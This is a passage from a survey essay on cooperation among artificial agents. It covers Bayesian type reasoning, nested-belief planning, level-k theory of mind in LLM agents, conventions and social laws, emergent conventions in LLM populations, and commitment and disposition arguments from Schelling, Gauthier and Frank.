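This early work offers definitions and designs but does not measure how much better such agents do, and Miceli and Cesta were still building theirs. The failures it was meant to prevent have since become a practical concern. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes teams of language-model agents in which one agent has a tool and another has a subtask that requires it. If neither realises that they should coordinate, the task stalls, even though each behaves rationally given what it knows. Duplicated work and gaps in coverage can have the same cause. Whether language models that are better at theory of mind succeed more often is a separate, empirical question.

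### Inferring what kind of partner one has

John knows a good deal about Carol, but an agent with an unfamiliar partner has to work out such things from what the partner does. One way to do this is type-based reasoning, which the game theorist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. The agent updates its beliefs in the same way as Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian players in the previous section, but it considers only a short list of types, each a complete description of how a partner might behave.

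Suppose a warehouse robot has a new partner that is either type A, which fetches the next item 80% of the time, or type B, which does so 30% of the time. The robot considers both equally likely, so it expects a fetch with probability 0.55. The partner then fetches two items in a row. Type A would do this with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and type B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The probability of type A is now

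0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) ≈ 0.88

and the robot expects a third fetch with probability 0.74. If it pays to leave the fetching to a partner who does it at least 70% of the time, the robot should now do so. One failure to fetch would bring type A back down to 0.67. As *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes, a few observations are often enough, provided that the partner's true type, or one close to it, is on the list. This speed is the main advantage over learning from scratch.

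Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, studied when the method can be trusted. Their agent looks ahead through possible futures, weights each by the current probabilities of the types, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The calculation includes what an action would reveal about the partner, so the agent sometimes tests a partner without a separate instruction to explore. They extended Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to settings where the physical situation also changes. If the partner has one fixed type, a grain of truth is again enough for the agent's predictions to become correct.

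Correct predictions don't always reveal the partner's type. In one of their examples, the partner is one of two types. Both types cooperate when the agent cooperates, but when the agent defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. After the switch, both types behave identically, so the agent can predict every later move without ever being sure which type its partner is.

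The method can also break down completely. Suppose the list contains one type that always plays A and another that always plays B, but the real partner switches between the two at random. Once the agent has seen both actions, both types have a likelihood of zero, because neither could have produced both actions, and the formula gives no answer. The agent can avoid this by adding the probabilities that each type gave to the observed actions instead of multiplying them. But adding leads to mistakes with steadier partners. If the partner always plays A, and the alternative is a type that plays A half the time, adding keeps the probability of the true type at 2/3 forever, while multiplying would move it toward 1.

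These problems arise even when the list of types includes the partner's true type. When it doesn't, using the list can be worse than having no model. Suppose the warehouse partner really fetches every second item, and the robot still considers only types A and B. Each pair of rounds has one fetch and one failure, which is slightly more likely under type B (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21) than under type A (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). After 40 rounds the robot is more than 99% sure that its partner is type B, but only because B is less wrong than A. It expects a fetch with probability 0.3 every time, although anyone watching the partner could easily predict exactly when the next one was coming.

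Albrecht and colleagues reply with a proof that an agent with inaccurate types can still complete its task optimally if its imagined interaction matches the real one closely enough in structure. They also give the agent a statistical test to run while it interacts, which checks whether the observed actions are plausible for a hypothesised type. The test was highly accurate in their experiments. With it, the warehouse robot would detect that type B is wrong, but it would not learn what to believe instead. Someone would still have to supply better types from expert knowledge, past data or the task description.

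### Beliefs about beliefs

A type can be a program whose inner workings nobody explains. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, have the agent represent what the other agent believes and wants, including what it believes about the agent itself. They start from the standard model of a lone decision-maker who can't see everything, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of

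⟨*S*, *A*, *T*, Ω, *O*, *R*⟩

where *S* is the set of states the world can be in, *A* the agent's actions, *T* the probabilities with which actions change the state, Ω the possible observations, *O* the probability of each observation, and *R* the rewards. Other agents can appear in this model only as noise in *T*. The agent may know that doors sometimes open by themselves, but it has no way to ask why.

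In an interactive POMDP, agent *i* faces

⟨*IS*ᵢ, *A*, *T*ᵢ, Ωᵢ, *O*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ⟩, with *IS*ᵢ = *S* × *M*ⱼ

The actions in *A* are now joint actions of both agents, and an "interactive state" combines a state of the world with a model of the other agent, *j*. Some models in *M*ⱼ are crude, such as one in which *j* chooses at random. Others are intentional models, in which *j* has beliefs, preferences and senses, and acts rationally on them. Agent *i* cannot see *j*'s model and can change it only by acting on the world and letting *j* observe the result.

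Since *j* may be modelling *i* in the same way, the beliefs could nest without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore define them in levels, starting at level 0. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent. In general, an agent at level *l* considers models of the other agent up to level *l* − 1.

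After each step, *i* updates its belief *b* about the state *s* and the model *m* of the other agent to a new belief *b*′:

*b*′(*s*′, *m*′) = β Σ_{*s*,*m*} *b*(*s*, *m*) Σ_{*aⱼ*} Pr(*aⱼ* | *m*) *T*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *O*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*, *oᵢ*) Σ_{*oⱼ*} *O*ⱼ(*s*′, *a*, *oⱼ*) τ(*m*, *aⱼ*, *oⱼ*, *m*′)

Read from the left, the equation starts with *i*'s old belief. Agent *i* works out what *j* would have done if *m* were true, and predicts how the joint action *a* changed the world. It then weighs how well this fits its own observation *oᵢ*. Finally, it considers everything *j* might have observed. τ is 1 if doing *aⱼ* and observing *oⱼ* would turn *m* into *m*′, and 0 if not. The constant β makes the probabilities add up to 1.

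The worked example is a game with two doors. Behind one is a prize with a payoff of 10, and behind the other is a tiger with a payoff of −100. An agent can open a door or listen for the tiger's growl. Listening has a payoff of −1 and locates the growl correctly 85% of the time. Two agents play side by side, and neither's choice directly affects the other's payoff. They interfere with each other only because opening a door moves the tiger to a random place, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. When one agent opens a door, the other usually hears a creak.

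Suppose *i* doesn't know where the tiger is and knows that *j* doesn't either.

1. Agent *i* solves *j*'s decision problem and concludes that *j* will listen.
2. It works out what *j* may come to believe. If the tiger is on the left, *j* will probably hear it there and put 0.85 on the left.
3. Agent *i* itself hears a growl on the left and no creak. It now puts 0.85 on the left, and it is about 75% sure that *j* also thinks the tiger is there.

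With one round to go, opening a door is worthwhile only for an agent that is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. So *i* can predict that *j*, which is 85% sure, would keep listening, and that *i*'s own information is safe for now.

This agent does no better than one that treats *j* as noise when only one round remains. With two rounds it does better, because it knows that *j* will choose differently as time runs out. With three the advantage grows, because it also tracks how *j*'s beliefs change. In one three-round case, the noise model assigns a probability of 0.1 to *j* opening each door in every round. With two rounds left, the interactive model puts these probabilities at about 0.01 and 0.03, so *i* can trust what it has heard more. These values were calculated for one small game in which *i* knows everything about *j* except its beliefs. They show that a correct model helps in this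 game, but not how often an agent will have one.

The computation required rises steeply with each level of nested beliefs. If the agent considers at most *M* models at each level, solving a problem at level *l* means solving on the order of *M*^*l* POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 10 at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Even a single POMDP is hard to solve. With a limited number of steps it is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and with unlimited steps no algorithm solves every case. The computation for type-based planning without nested beliefs also grows exponentially, with factors such as the number of players. In practice, designers limit how far ahead the agent looks or have it sample a few possible futures.

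More computing power wouldn't remove the regress. An optimal agent would have to model the other agent's model of it, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. The reflective oracle of the previous section avoids this impossibility, but it is an idealised device that real programs can approximate. Stopping the modelling at a fixed level makes the problem finite, but the agent may then fail to predict anyone who reasons one level deeper.

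### How many levels are worth having

Level-k reasoning keeps the nesting but requires much less calculation. A level-0 player does not reason about the other player's reasoning. A level-1 player assumes the other is at level 0 and plays a best response, a level-2 player assumes the other is at level 1, and so on.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a level-0 player is one who expects the opponent to repeat the last move. After a round in which both players chose rock, a level-0 player chooses paper. A level-1 player expects paper and chooses scissors, and a level-2 player expects scissors and chooses rock. A level-3 player expects rock and chooses paper, the same move as the level-0 player, because the game has only three moves.

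de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated agents that reason in this way but don't commit themselves to one level. They call the levels orders of theory of mind. A second-order agent makes a prediction at each order it is capable of, and gains confidence in a higher order only when that order gets something right that the lower ones got wrong. It can therefore drop down to play against a simpler opponent. The researchers matched each agent against an opponent one order below it in four zero-sum games, where random play guarantees an average of zero. Three were versions of rock-paper-scissors. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and spends one per round, and the higher token wins the round.

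Agents with first-order theory of mind clearly beat opponents with none, and second-order agents clearly beat first-order ones in most conditions. The third order added little. In Limited Bidding, third-order agents' average advantage exceeded 0.1 (where 1 is the best possible result) only against an opponent that didn't learn at all. The fourth order added almost nothing, and in ordinary rock-paper-scissors between agents at that depth, the faster learner won.

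De Weerd and colleagues tested whether third-order agents gain little because three moves leave room for only three predictions. In a version with five moves, each beaten by exactly one other, third-order agents still gained only a small advantage. They attribute this to the opponent's behaviour. Both players move to higher orders of reasoning as their predictions succeed. When the third-order agent uses an order that the second-order opponent cannot model, all of the opponent's predictions fail, so it loses confidence and returns to simple play. The third-order agent then moves to a lower order to exploit this, but the opponent recognises the new pattern and moves up again, so the third-order agent must keep adjusting to a changing strategy.

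Theory of mind also did worse when opponents were harder to predict. In a version where each move loses to two others, a slow-learning second-order agent lost to a first-order one. In the simple games, agents seemed to benefit more from remembering what the opponent had done than from representing what it thought, which favours the first position. But in Limited Bidding, which requires planning over several rounds, theory of mind gave benefits that memory didn't.

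When agents have to coordinate, an extra level of reasoning about the partner can seriously hurt their performance. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents choose between two options for 15 rounds. Each pair earned 5 points for each round in which their choices differed, up to 75. The pairs started from a round in which both agents had chosen the same option, and each agent saw only its partner's last choice. All the agents ran on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, and were set up to reason at a fixed order of theory of mind.

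| | Partner of order 0 | Partner of order 1 | Partner of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order 0** | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| **Order 1** | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| **Order 2** | 0 | 75 | 0 |

Two first-order agents each expect the other to switch, so neither does, and they fail in every round. Two zero-order agents also fail every time, because both switch. An agent that tossed a coin would have averaged 37.5 with any of these partners, so a wrong model was much worse than none. An agent whose partner is at order 0 succeeds if it moves up to order 1, but fails again if it moves on to order 2. Misaligned pairs were also slower in the cooking game Overcooked. They took 84 to 100 steps on average to deliver a soup, compared with 44 to 51 for aligned pairs. The limit was 100 steps, which counted as failure.

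Mu and colleagues then built an agent that treats the three orders as types and estimates which one its partner has. This agent scored at least 70 with every fixed partner in the same game. When it played with a copy of itself, its score depended on how it made the estimate. A version that always chose the order with the best record so far scored 0, because both copies changed their estimates at the same time. A version that picked an order at random, favouring those with better records, averaged 68, because the randomness let the copies change their estimates at different times.

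Reasoning depth mattered less when several answers were right. With three options instead of two, and with the language model set to be less predictable, most mismatched pairs scored above 50. In another Overcooked comparison, which included partners not run by language models, the adaptive agents averaged 48 or 49 steps, and a conventional reinforcement-learning agent with no theory-of-mind component averaged 49. The explicit model therefore prevented a serious failure in agents that reason at a fixed depth, but gave hardly any advantage over an agent that had learned to play the game.

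### Partners that no model can reach

The models so far are ways of adapting to a particular partner. Loftin and colleagues, whose no-regret agents appeared in the previous section, ask what an agent can count on if all it knows is that its partner is socially intelligent. They define this by two requirements:

- The agent must be *consistent*. Whatever its partner does, its average regret per round stays below a small number ε with high probability.
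- It must be *compatible* with the other agents of its class. When they play together, their payoffs come within ε of a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, meaning here an equilibrium of the single-round game that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

In the corridor, two robots that always keep right have no regret, but each earns 1 although both could earn 1.2, so for a small ε they are not compatible. A weaker version of consistency replaces the usual regret with a comparison to a simple agent that models its partner by counting how often the partner has played each action, then plays the best response to those frequencies. Loftin and colleagues consider this version more realistic for humans, who are unlikely to follow a no-regret algorithm.

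Knowing that a partner meets the definition is not enough to cooperate with it. Agents that meet the definition protect themselves and cooperate efficiently with one another, but any class of them could adopt the secret opening moves from the previous section. If the interaction is long, the members lose almost nothing by playing the opening, so the class still meets the definition. With two actions and a 20-move opening, a newcomer who guesses has about one chance in a million of getting it right.

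Better modelling can't close this gap. The newcomer could satisfy the condition in Albrecht's theorem by putting every possible code on its list of types. But the payoffs don't favour one code over another, and the first wrong move ends the test before the newcomer has learned anything useful. So no agent can be sure that every such class will treat it as a member.

The newcomer can still work with a partner that has fallen back on a consistent learning rule. Loftin and colleagues reduce the problem to this case and leave open whether a single agent could learn to cooperate with every consistent learner. Understanding how the partner learns would help in some games. A robot that persistently keeps left will teach such a partner to keep left too, and both will then earn 1.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, such a partner will end up defecting almost all the time, and even a newcomer that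 predicts this perfectly can't change it.

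## The view that an agent should follow conventions and norms

The newcomer in the previous section failed because it couldn't guess a group's secret opening moves. If someone had told it the moves, it would have needed no model of its partners. Supporters of the third position generalise from cases like this. When the agents in a building share a pattern of behaviour, each one only has to know the pattern and expect the others to follow it, and can ignore what each robot it meets believes and wants. In this section, success means the agent's own payoff when an agent is deciding whether to follow a pattern, and the group's result when a designer is choosing among patterns.

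### Lewis on why people conform

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in 1969. He treated a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a coordination problem that keeps coming up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition. A regularity R in a population's behaviour is a convention if it is common knowledge that, whenever the situation arises:

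1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers general conformity to R, as long as all but one conform.
5. Everyone would feel the same about some alternative to R, if all but one conformed to that instead.

Keeping right in the corridor meets these conditions, and it is arbitrary because the robots could all keep left instead. A goal-rational agent needs no special disposition to conform, since conforming is a best response when the others conform. Condition 4 goes further than a Nash equilibrium because each robot also wants the *others* to keep right, since a single robot keeping left would get in its way.

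A convention can also settle a mild conflict. Suppose a phone call is cut off and whoever calls back pays for it. The one who calls gets a payoff of 1 and the one who waits gets 2, but both get 0 if both call or both wait. Two agents trying to outguess each other can fail repeatedly, as evenly matched pairs of language-model agents did in work by Mu and colleagues. If the custom is that the original caller calls back, neither has to guess.

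Lewis's definition requires "common knowledge", which means that everyone must know that the conditions hold, know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Taken literally, this brings back the nested beliefs that conventions were supposed to make unnecessary, and Binmore and others have attacked the requirement. The philosopher Tyler Burge also objected that Lewis credits people with too much understanding. Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members still speak by convention, although they know of no alternative. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) counts common knowledge among the definition's "bells and whistles" and says that later work has kept the core idea that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems. On this looser reading, an agent can follow a convention if it knows what others usually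 do.

### How a norm differs

An agent that breaks a pure convention mostly hurts itself, at least when everyone else conforms. But a norm can require something the agent would rather not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, in which people prefer to follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it *ought* to be followed.

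The second expectation matters because disapproval can change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, defecting raises a player's payoff by at most 2. If disapproval lowers a defector's payoff by more than that, cooperating becomes the best response whatever the other player does. Without disapproval, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium for players who meet only once, so it cannot be a convention in Lewis's sense.

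Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms. Someone who breaks an established convention acts against everyone's preferences, including their own, so others are likely to reproach or distrust them. Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, and that rational agents could follow a convention without anyone enforcing it. A fleet of robots, for example, can all keep right without reacting to one that keeps left.

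### Laws that a designer imposes

Lewis described conventions that people already have, and Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, asked how a designer could give them to machines. In one of their examples, a Stanford building was to be filled with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could control them all, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might spend nearly all their time negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a social law, which forbids certain actions in certain states. Each programmer gives up the forbidden actions and in return can rely on the other robots not to take them.

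They worked this out for robots on a grid of *n* × *n* points, where two robots at the same point have collided. If the robots can't sense each other, the designer can make them all follow one snaking route that passes through every point. This prevents collisions, but on a 100 × 100 grid a robot may travel nearly 10,000 steps to reach the point beside it.

A better law is possible if robots can see others one point away. The designer lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the first one. Robots move right along its odd rows and left along its even rows, down its odd columns and up its even ones. Whoever reaches a junction first goes first, and robots on columns win ties. A robot leaves the streets only to reach a destination inside a block, where stricter rules apply. Provided the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of *n*, there are no collisions, and a trip that would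 take *t* steps on an empty grid takes about

*t* + 2*n*

steps on a shared one. A trip of length *n* thus takes about three times as long. Most of the delay comes from a compulsory wait inside the blocks. If robots can stop and start cheaply, so that the first move after a stop takes only 1.5 steps, the designer can drop the wait, and a trip takes about 1.5*t*. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore suggest that better acceleration may be worth more than a sophisticated communication scheme.

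Each robot can still choose where to go and in what order, without knowing the others' plans. Shoham and Tennenholtz want laws in general to strike this balance. They call a law useful if an agent can always get from any important state to any other by a legal plan that is certain to work, whatever the others legally do. A law fails this test if it restricts so little that other agents can ruin the plan, or so much that the agent has no legal plan.

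Finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states. Roughly, this means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method of finding one stays fast as the problem grows. A slow search may be acceptable, because the designer has to do it only once, before the agents start work. The search is fast when each state offers few possible transitions, few states are important, the plans between the important states are short, and those plans pass through a predictable sequence of states. Dropping any one of the last three conditions makes the problem NP-complete again. The search is also fast when an agent's state divides into parts, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part.

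A social law designed for one set of agents' abilities and goals may fit poorly when these change. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, therefore looked for the useful law with the fewest constraints, which leaves each agent as free as possible to adopt new behaviour without interfering with the others. This helps when one agent changes, but the law doesn't cover kinds of interference that the designer never considered.

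### Laws that pay to break

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that all agents would obey the laws. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, objected that an agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else obeys. This objection doesn't apply to keeping right, because an agent that keeps left while the others keep right gets blocked. But it does apply to another law Shoham and Tennenholtz suggest, that robots should return public tools to their places. A robot that drops its tool wherever it finishes saves itself a trip, and it still finds the other tools where law-abiding robots have put them.

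The objection hardly applies to a fleet with one owner, who can program every robot to return its tools. It matters when agents have different designers, each of whom wants their own agent to do well. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore require stability: no agent should have an incentive to deviate from the agreed strategy. They recommend publishing the rules of an interaction together with a strategy that is in Nash equilibrium under those rules. A designer who expects others to use the strategy then has no reason to choose a different one, and the arrangement can last as agents come and go. Auctions, covered in a later section, apply the same principle.

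Greater stability can mean less efficiency. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compared two negotiating mechanisms for agents that keep the value of their goals private, and found that the strict mechanism was more stable but less efficient than the tolerant one. Tennenholtz (1998), in *stable social laws*, later conceded that the theory of social laws had neglected stability, and that agents' designers might consider some laws irrational.

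### Conventions that nobody designs

If designers don't know which agents will turn up, they can't work out a law in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz had already begun experiments on whether agents could reach one by trial and error. Their *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997) analyses a rule called highest cumulative reward. An agent following this rule switches to another action only if that action has earned it a higher total payoff in recent meetings than its current one.

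Suppose each robot in a group chooses the side, left or right, with the higher total payoff over its recent meetings. Two robots that choose the same side each get 1, and two that block each other each lose 1. A robot that has kept left in its last four meetings, succeeding once and failing three times, has a total of −2 for left. It hasn't tried right, so that total is 0, and it switches. The robot can follow this rule without observing the population or reasoning about its partner. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, in a simple coordination game like this, the probability that agents using the rule reach a convention gets as close to 1 as one likes, given enough time, and that they then never leave it.

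The same permanence can trap the robots in a poor convention. Suppose matching on the left now yields 1.2, as in the original corridor. If every robot has kept right for as long as it can remember, its total for right is positive and its total for left is 0, so it will never try the left. Better reasoning wouldn't help a robot acting alone either, because keeping left yields more than keeping right only when over 2/4.2, or about 48%, of the robots it meets also keep left.

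Inefficient human norms can also persist, sometimes because people misjudge one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords were. Bicchieri points out that inefficiency alone isn't enough to end a norm. Corruption can persist even when it brings a society close to collapse.

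### Conventions among language models

Language models can develop conventions without a designer or a special rule for forming them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24, all running on the same model. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see the choices and scores from its last five games, but the researchers didn't tell it that it belonged to a population. Its only stated objective was to maximise its own points.

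With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using a single name by round 15. Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly. The agents mostly behaved as a simple reward-based rule would predict. In a version with two names, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated a name after a first success 99.4% of the time and changed it after a first failure 97.3% of the time.

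The choice of name was less arbitrary than Lewis's definition suggests. At their first move, with no memory of earlier games, agents chose Q and M about equally often. But populations running on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs, those running on Llama 2 in 36 of 40, and those running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 26 of 40. The bias came from how the agents responded to particular histories. After two failures, a Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q chose M next with probability 0.85, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q next with probability 0.45. Differences like this added up over many games. Testing agents individually wouldn't have revealed the outcome, and a designer who relies on a population to find its own convention may not get a neutral choice. Agreeing on either name earned the same reward, so the experiment didn't test whether such a bias could lead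 a group to a worse option.

Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. They started with a population in which every agent used one name, then replaced some members with committed agents that always used the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Population | To overturn Q | To overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
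| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Controlled experiments with people have found that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the language models, this threshold ranged from zero (Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q by themselves) to two-thirds. Either extreme could be a problem, because one stubborn agent in 48 could redirect a Llama 3 population, while a Llama 2 population could keep a convention that most of its members had stopped using.

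These results come from older models playing a very simple game, and each population contained only one model. Critics also argued that we can't distinguish an apparent emergent convention from data leakage, in which a model reproduces something from its training text. Ashery and colleagues had already tried reworded instructions and names made of random characters, and biased agreement still appeared. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) acknowledges that more work is needed. The source of the skill makes little difference to an agent's payoff, as long as the skill works with the partners the agent meets. An agent from a population that uses Q would still fail on its first visit to one that uses M.

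### Agents that can decide to break a norm

A visiting agent needs to learn the local rules and sometimes to ignore them. A robot that is unable to keep left will wait forever behind a crate that has fallen on the right. Lybäck (1999), in *Transient Diversity in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes a more flexible design by Magnus Boman, in which norms either change the information an agent uses to decide or filter out unwanted actions. The agent doesn't necessarily reason about the norms, which keeps its decisions simple.

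*Deliberative Normative Agents* (1999), by Cristiano Castelfranchi, Frank Dignum, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur, proposes an architecture for agents that reason about norms. It represents norms explicitly, separately from the agent's goals and beliefs about the world. The agent can learn a norm by being told it and can decide whether to adopt it. An adopted norm then acts as a goal about the agent's own decision-making, and influences which goals it forms, which it pursues and which plans it considers. The agent can still violate the norm deliberately if something more important is at stake. The robot behind the crate could recognise that the rule exists to prevent blockages, see that nobody is coming, and go round on the left.

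An agent that can decide when to break a norm could handle cases that the norm's designers didn't foresee, but it loses some of the benefit of having norms. Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots could plan alone because they could count on one another to obey. If each robot may make exceptions, the others have to predict when it will do so, which again requires them to model its mind. The agent itself also has to judge how others will react to a violation.

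### Learning what is appropriate

Designers can't write down every norm, and people often can't put the ones they follow into words. Joel Leibo and colleagues, in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), argue that people learn appropriate behaviour from the practice of their group. On their account, a person usually acts by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and completing the pattern from experience. Approval and disapproval from others shape these patterns, but the person doesn't need to calculate rewards when choosing. What counts as appropriate varies with the group, the setting and the person's role. For example, a joke that is fine among friends may be wrong in a courtroom. Leibo and colleagues therefore don't expect one set of rules to suit an AI system everywhere.

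This theory treats variation between groups as normal. It also fits language models well, since they learn by completing patterns in human text. But copying what people do isn't always a good way to learn their norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms cites a report that the Ik, then starving hunter-gatherers, went out of their way to hunt alone because anyone hunting with others would have had to share the catch. An agent that imitated them would learn to hunt alone but miss the sharing norm that explained why they did it.

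Copying can also suppress improvements. Lybäck gives the example of a robot football team that treats the typical way of playing as the correct way. It might remove a goalkeeper for standing in unusual positions, even if that goalkeeper was very successful. He suggests that a norm should instead identify behaviour that harms the performance of the individual or the team. The agent would then need a way to judge harm without relying on custom.

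Even within a group, people may share only part of a practice. *Modelling Agents Endowed with Social Practices* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2018) models routines that guide what people expect of one another. In its example, Bob normally drives his children to school and then on to work, and Alice can predict this without thinking about his motives. One day the children aren't at home. Bob has no habit for this situation, so Alice can't predict what he will do from his usual routine. She reasons that he still needs to get to work, that it is too wet to cycle, and that without the school run he may reconsider the car. She suggests the train, and Bob, who has recently begun to care more about the environment, agrees.

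## The view that an agent should bind itself or weigh others' interests

Neither a convention nor a better model of the partner can make cooperation the best response in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of the fourth position think agents fail to cooperate because they always take the best immediate action. They would give the agent a social disposition, either by binding it in advance to act in a certain way or by making it count others' payoffs as well as its own. Success in this section means the agent's own payoff, though the firefighting simulations near the end also measure the group's result.

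### Gaining by giving up a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $16,000 to everyone else. The buyer signs an enforceable contract to pay a third party $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. With the penalty, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the contract must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

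Two competing firms can show how much a commitment is worth. Each chooses how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total output. If the other firm makes *y*, a firm that makes *x* earns

*x*(12 − *x* − *y*)

and its best response is to make (12 − *y*)/2. Two payoff maximisers therefore make 4 each, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now suppose firm A has bound itself to make 6, and firm B knows it. B's best response is to make 3, which brings the price to 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9.

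| A makes | B makes | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6, and B knows | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 6, but B doesn't know | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 3, and B knows | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| 6 | 6, also bound | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, also bound | 18 | 18 |

A's commitment pays only if B can see it. If B doesn't know about it, B still makes 4, and A earns 12, less than it would have earned without committing. The commitment must also be to produce more. A firm that visibly limits itself to 3 earns only 13.5, because its rival expands in response. The two firms would earn the most together if both made 3, but neither can bring that about alone.

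The usual difficulty with Schelling's idea is credibility. Once B has settled on 3, A could earn more (20.25) by cutting its output from 6 to 4.5. If B expects A to do this, it has no reason to believe that A will produce 6. The commitment therefore works only if A really cannot change its mind and B knows this. If both firms bind themselves to 6, neither earns anything.

A goal-rational agent can still use commitments. If it can sign a binding contract and understands the benefit, it will sign. It can go wrong when it has no way to bind itself, because it will then reconsider at every step and other agents will expect it to.

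### Dispositions that others can recognise

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to do without the contract. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared a straightforward maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, with a constrained maximiser. The constrained maximiser cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate too, as long as it expects to do better this way than if everyone defected. Otherwise it defects. Gauthier thought people are "translucent", meaning others can tell their disposition more often than they would by chance, but not always.

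How much translucency is needed depends on the payoffs. Take the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, and let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1. The average payoffs are

constrained: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

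straightforward: 1 + 4*rq*

If half the population are constrained maximisers, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, they average 1.7 and straightforward maximisers average 1.4. If recognition is worse, with *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.3, constrained maximisers do worse than straightforward ones, averaging 1.45 against 1.6.

Derek Parfit and other philosophers objected that a disposition can be worth having without making the actions it leads to rational. By the time an agent has to keep an agreement, its partner has already chosen, and the agent would still gain more by breaking it. This objection matters a great deal for a person deciding what to do, but less for a designer, who can build in the disposition and give the agent no way to reconsider. The designer still has to make the disposition visible to other agents.

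The economist Robert Frank suggested in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions lead people both to bind themselves and to weigh others' interests. In his example, Smith wants Jones's $200 briefcase, and Jones would have to give up $300 in earnings to take a thief to court. If Jones cares only about money, Smith can steal the briefcase safely. But if Smith can see that Jones would be furious and sue anyway, Smith leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never has to lose the $300. Similarly, a person who would feel guilty about being dishonest is a safer partner.

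Critics object that if signs of honesty attract partners, cheats who can fake them will do best, and the signs will eventually become worthless. Frank replied that blushes and facial expressions are hard to control, and that checking for them takes effort. Few people bother to check when cheats are rare, so cheating spreads until checking becomes worthwhile and honest people can find one another. He therefore expected both honest people and cheats to persist. A software agent cannot blush, and it can effortlessly produce a sentence such as "I always keep my promises", so a designer would need some other signal that is hard to fake.

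### Which dispositions survive

Schelling, Gauthier and Frank worked with selected cases. Economists have since asked which dispositions would survive if agents with higher payoffs became more common over time. In these models, an agent chooses whatever its preferences favour, but its true payoff determines how fast its type spreads. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved a very general result of this kind. Its main conditions are:

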